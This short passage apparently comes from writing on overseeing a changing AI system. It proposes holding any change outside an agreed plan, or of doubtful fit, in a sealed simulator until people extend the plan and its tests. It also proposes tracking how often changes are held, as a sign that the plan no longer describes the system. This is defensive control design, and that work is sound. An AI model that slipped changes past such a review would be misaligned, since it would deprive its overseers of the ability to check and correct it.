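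Designers therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. The safest is to hold a change in a sealed simulator if it falls outside the plan, or if reviewers can't confidently place it inside, and to keep it there until people have extended the plan and its tests. Designers should also record how often this happens. If 2 per cent of changes are held in the first month and 40 per cent in the sixth, the plan no longer describes the system, and people should write a new one before letting the system continue.
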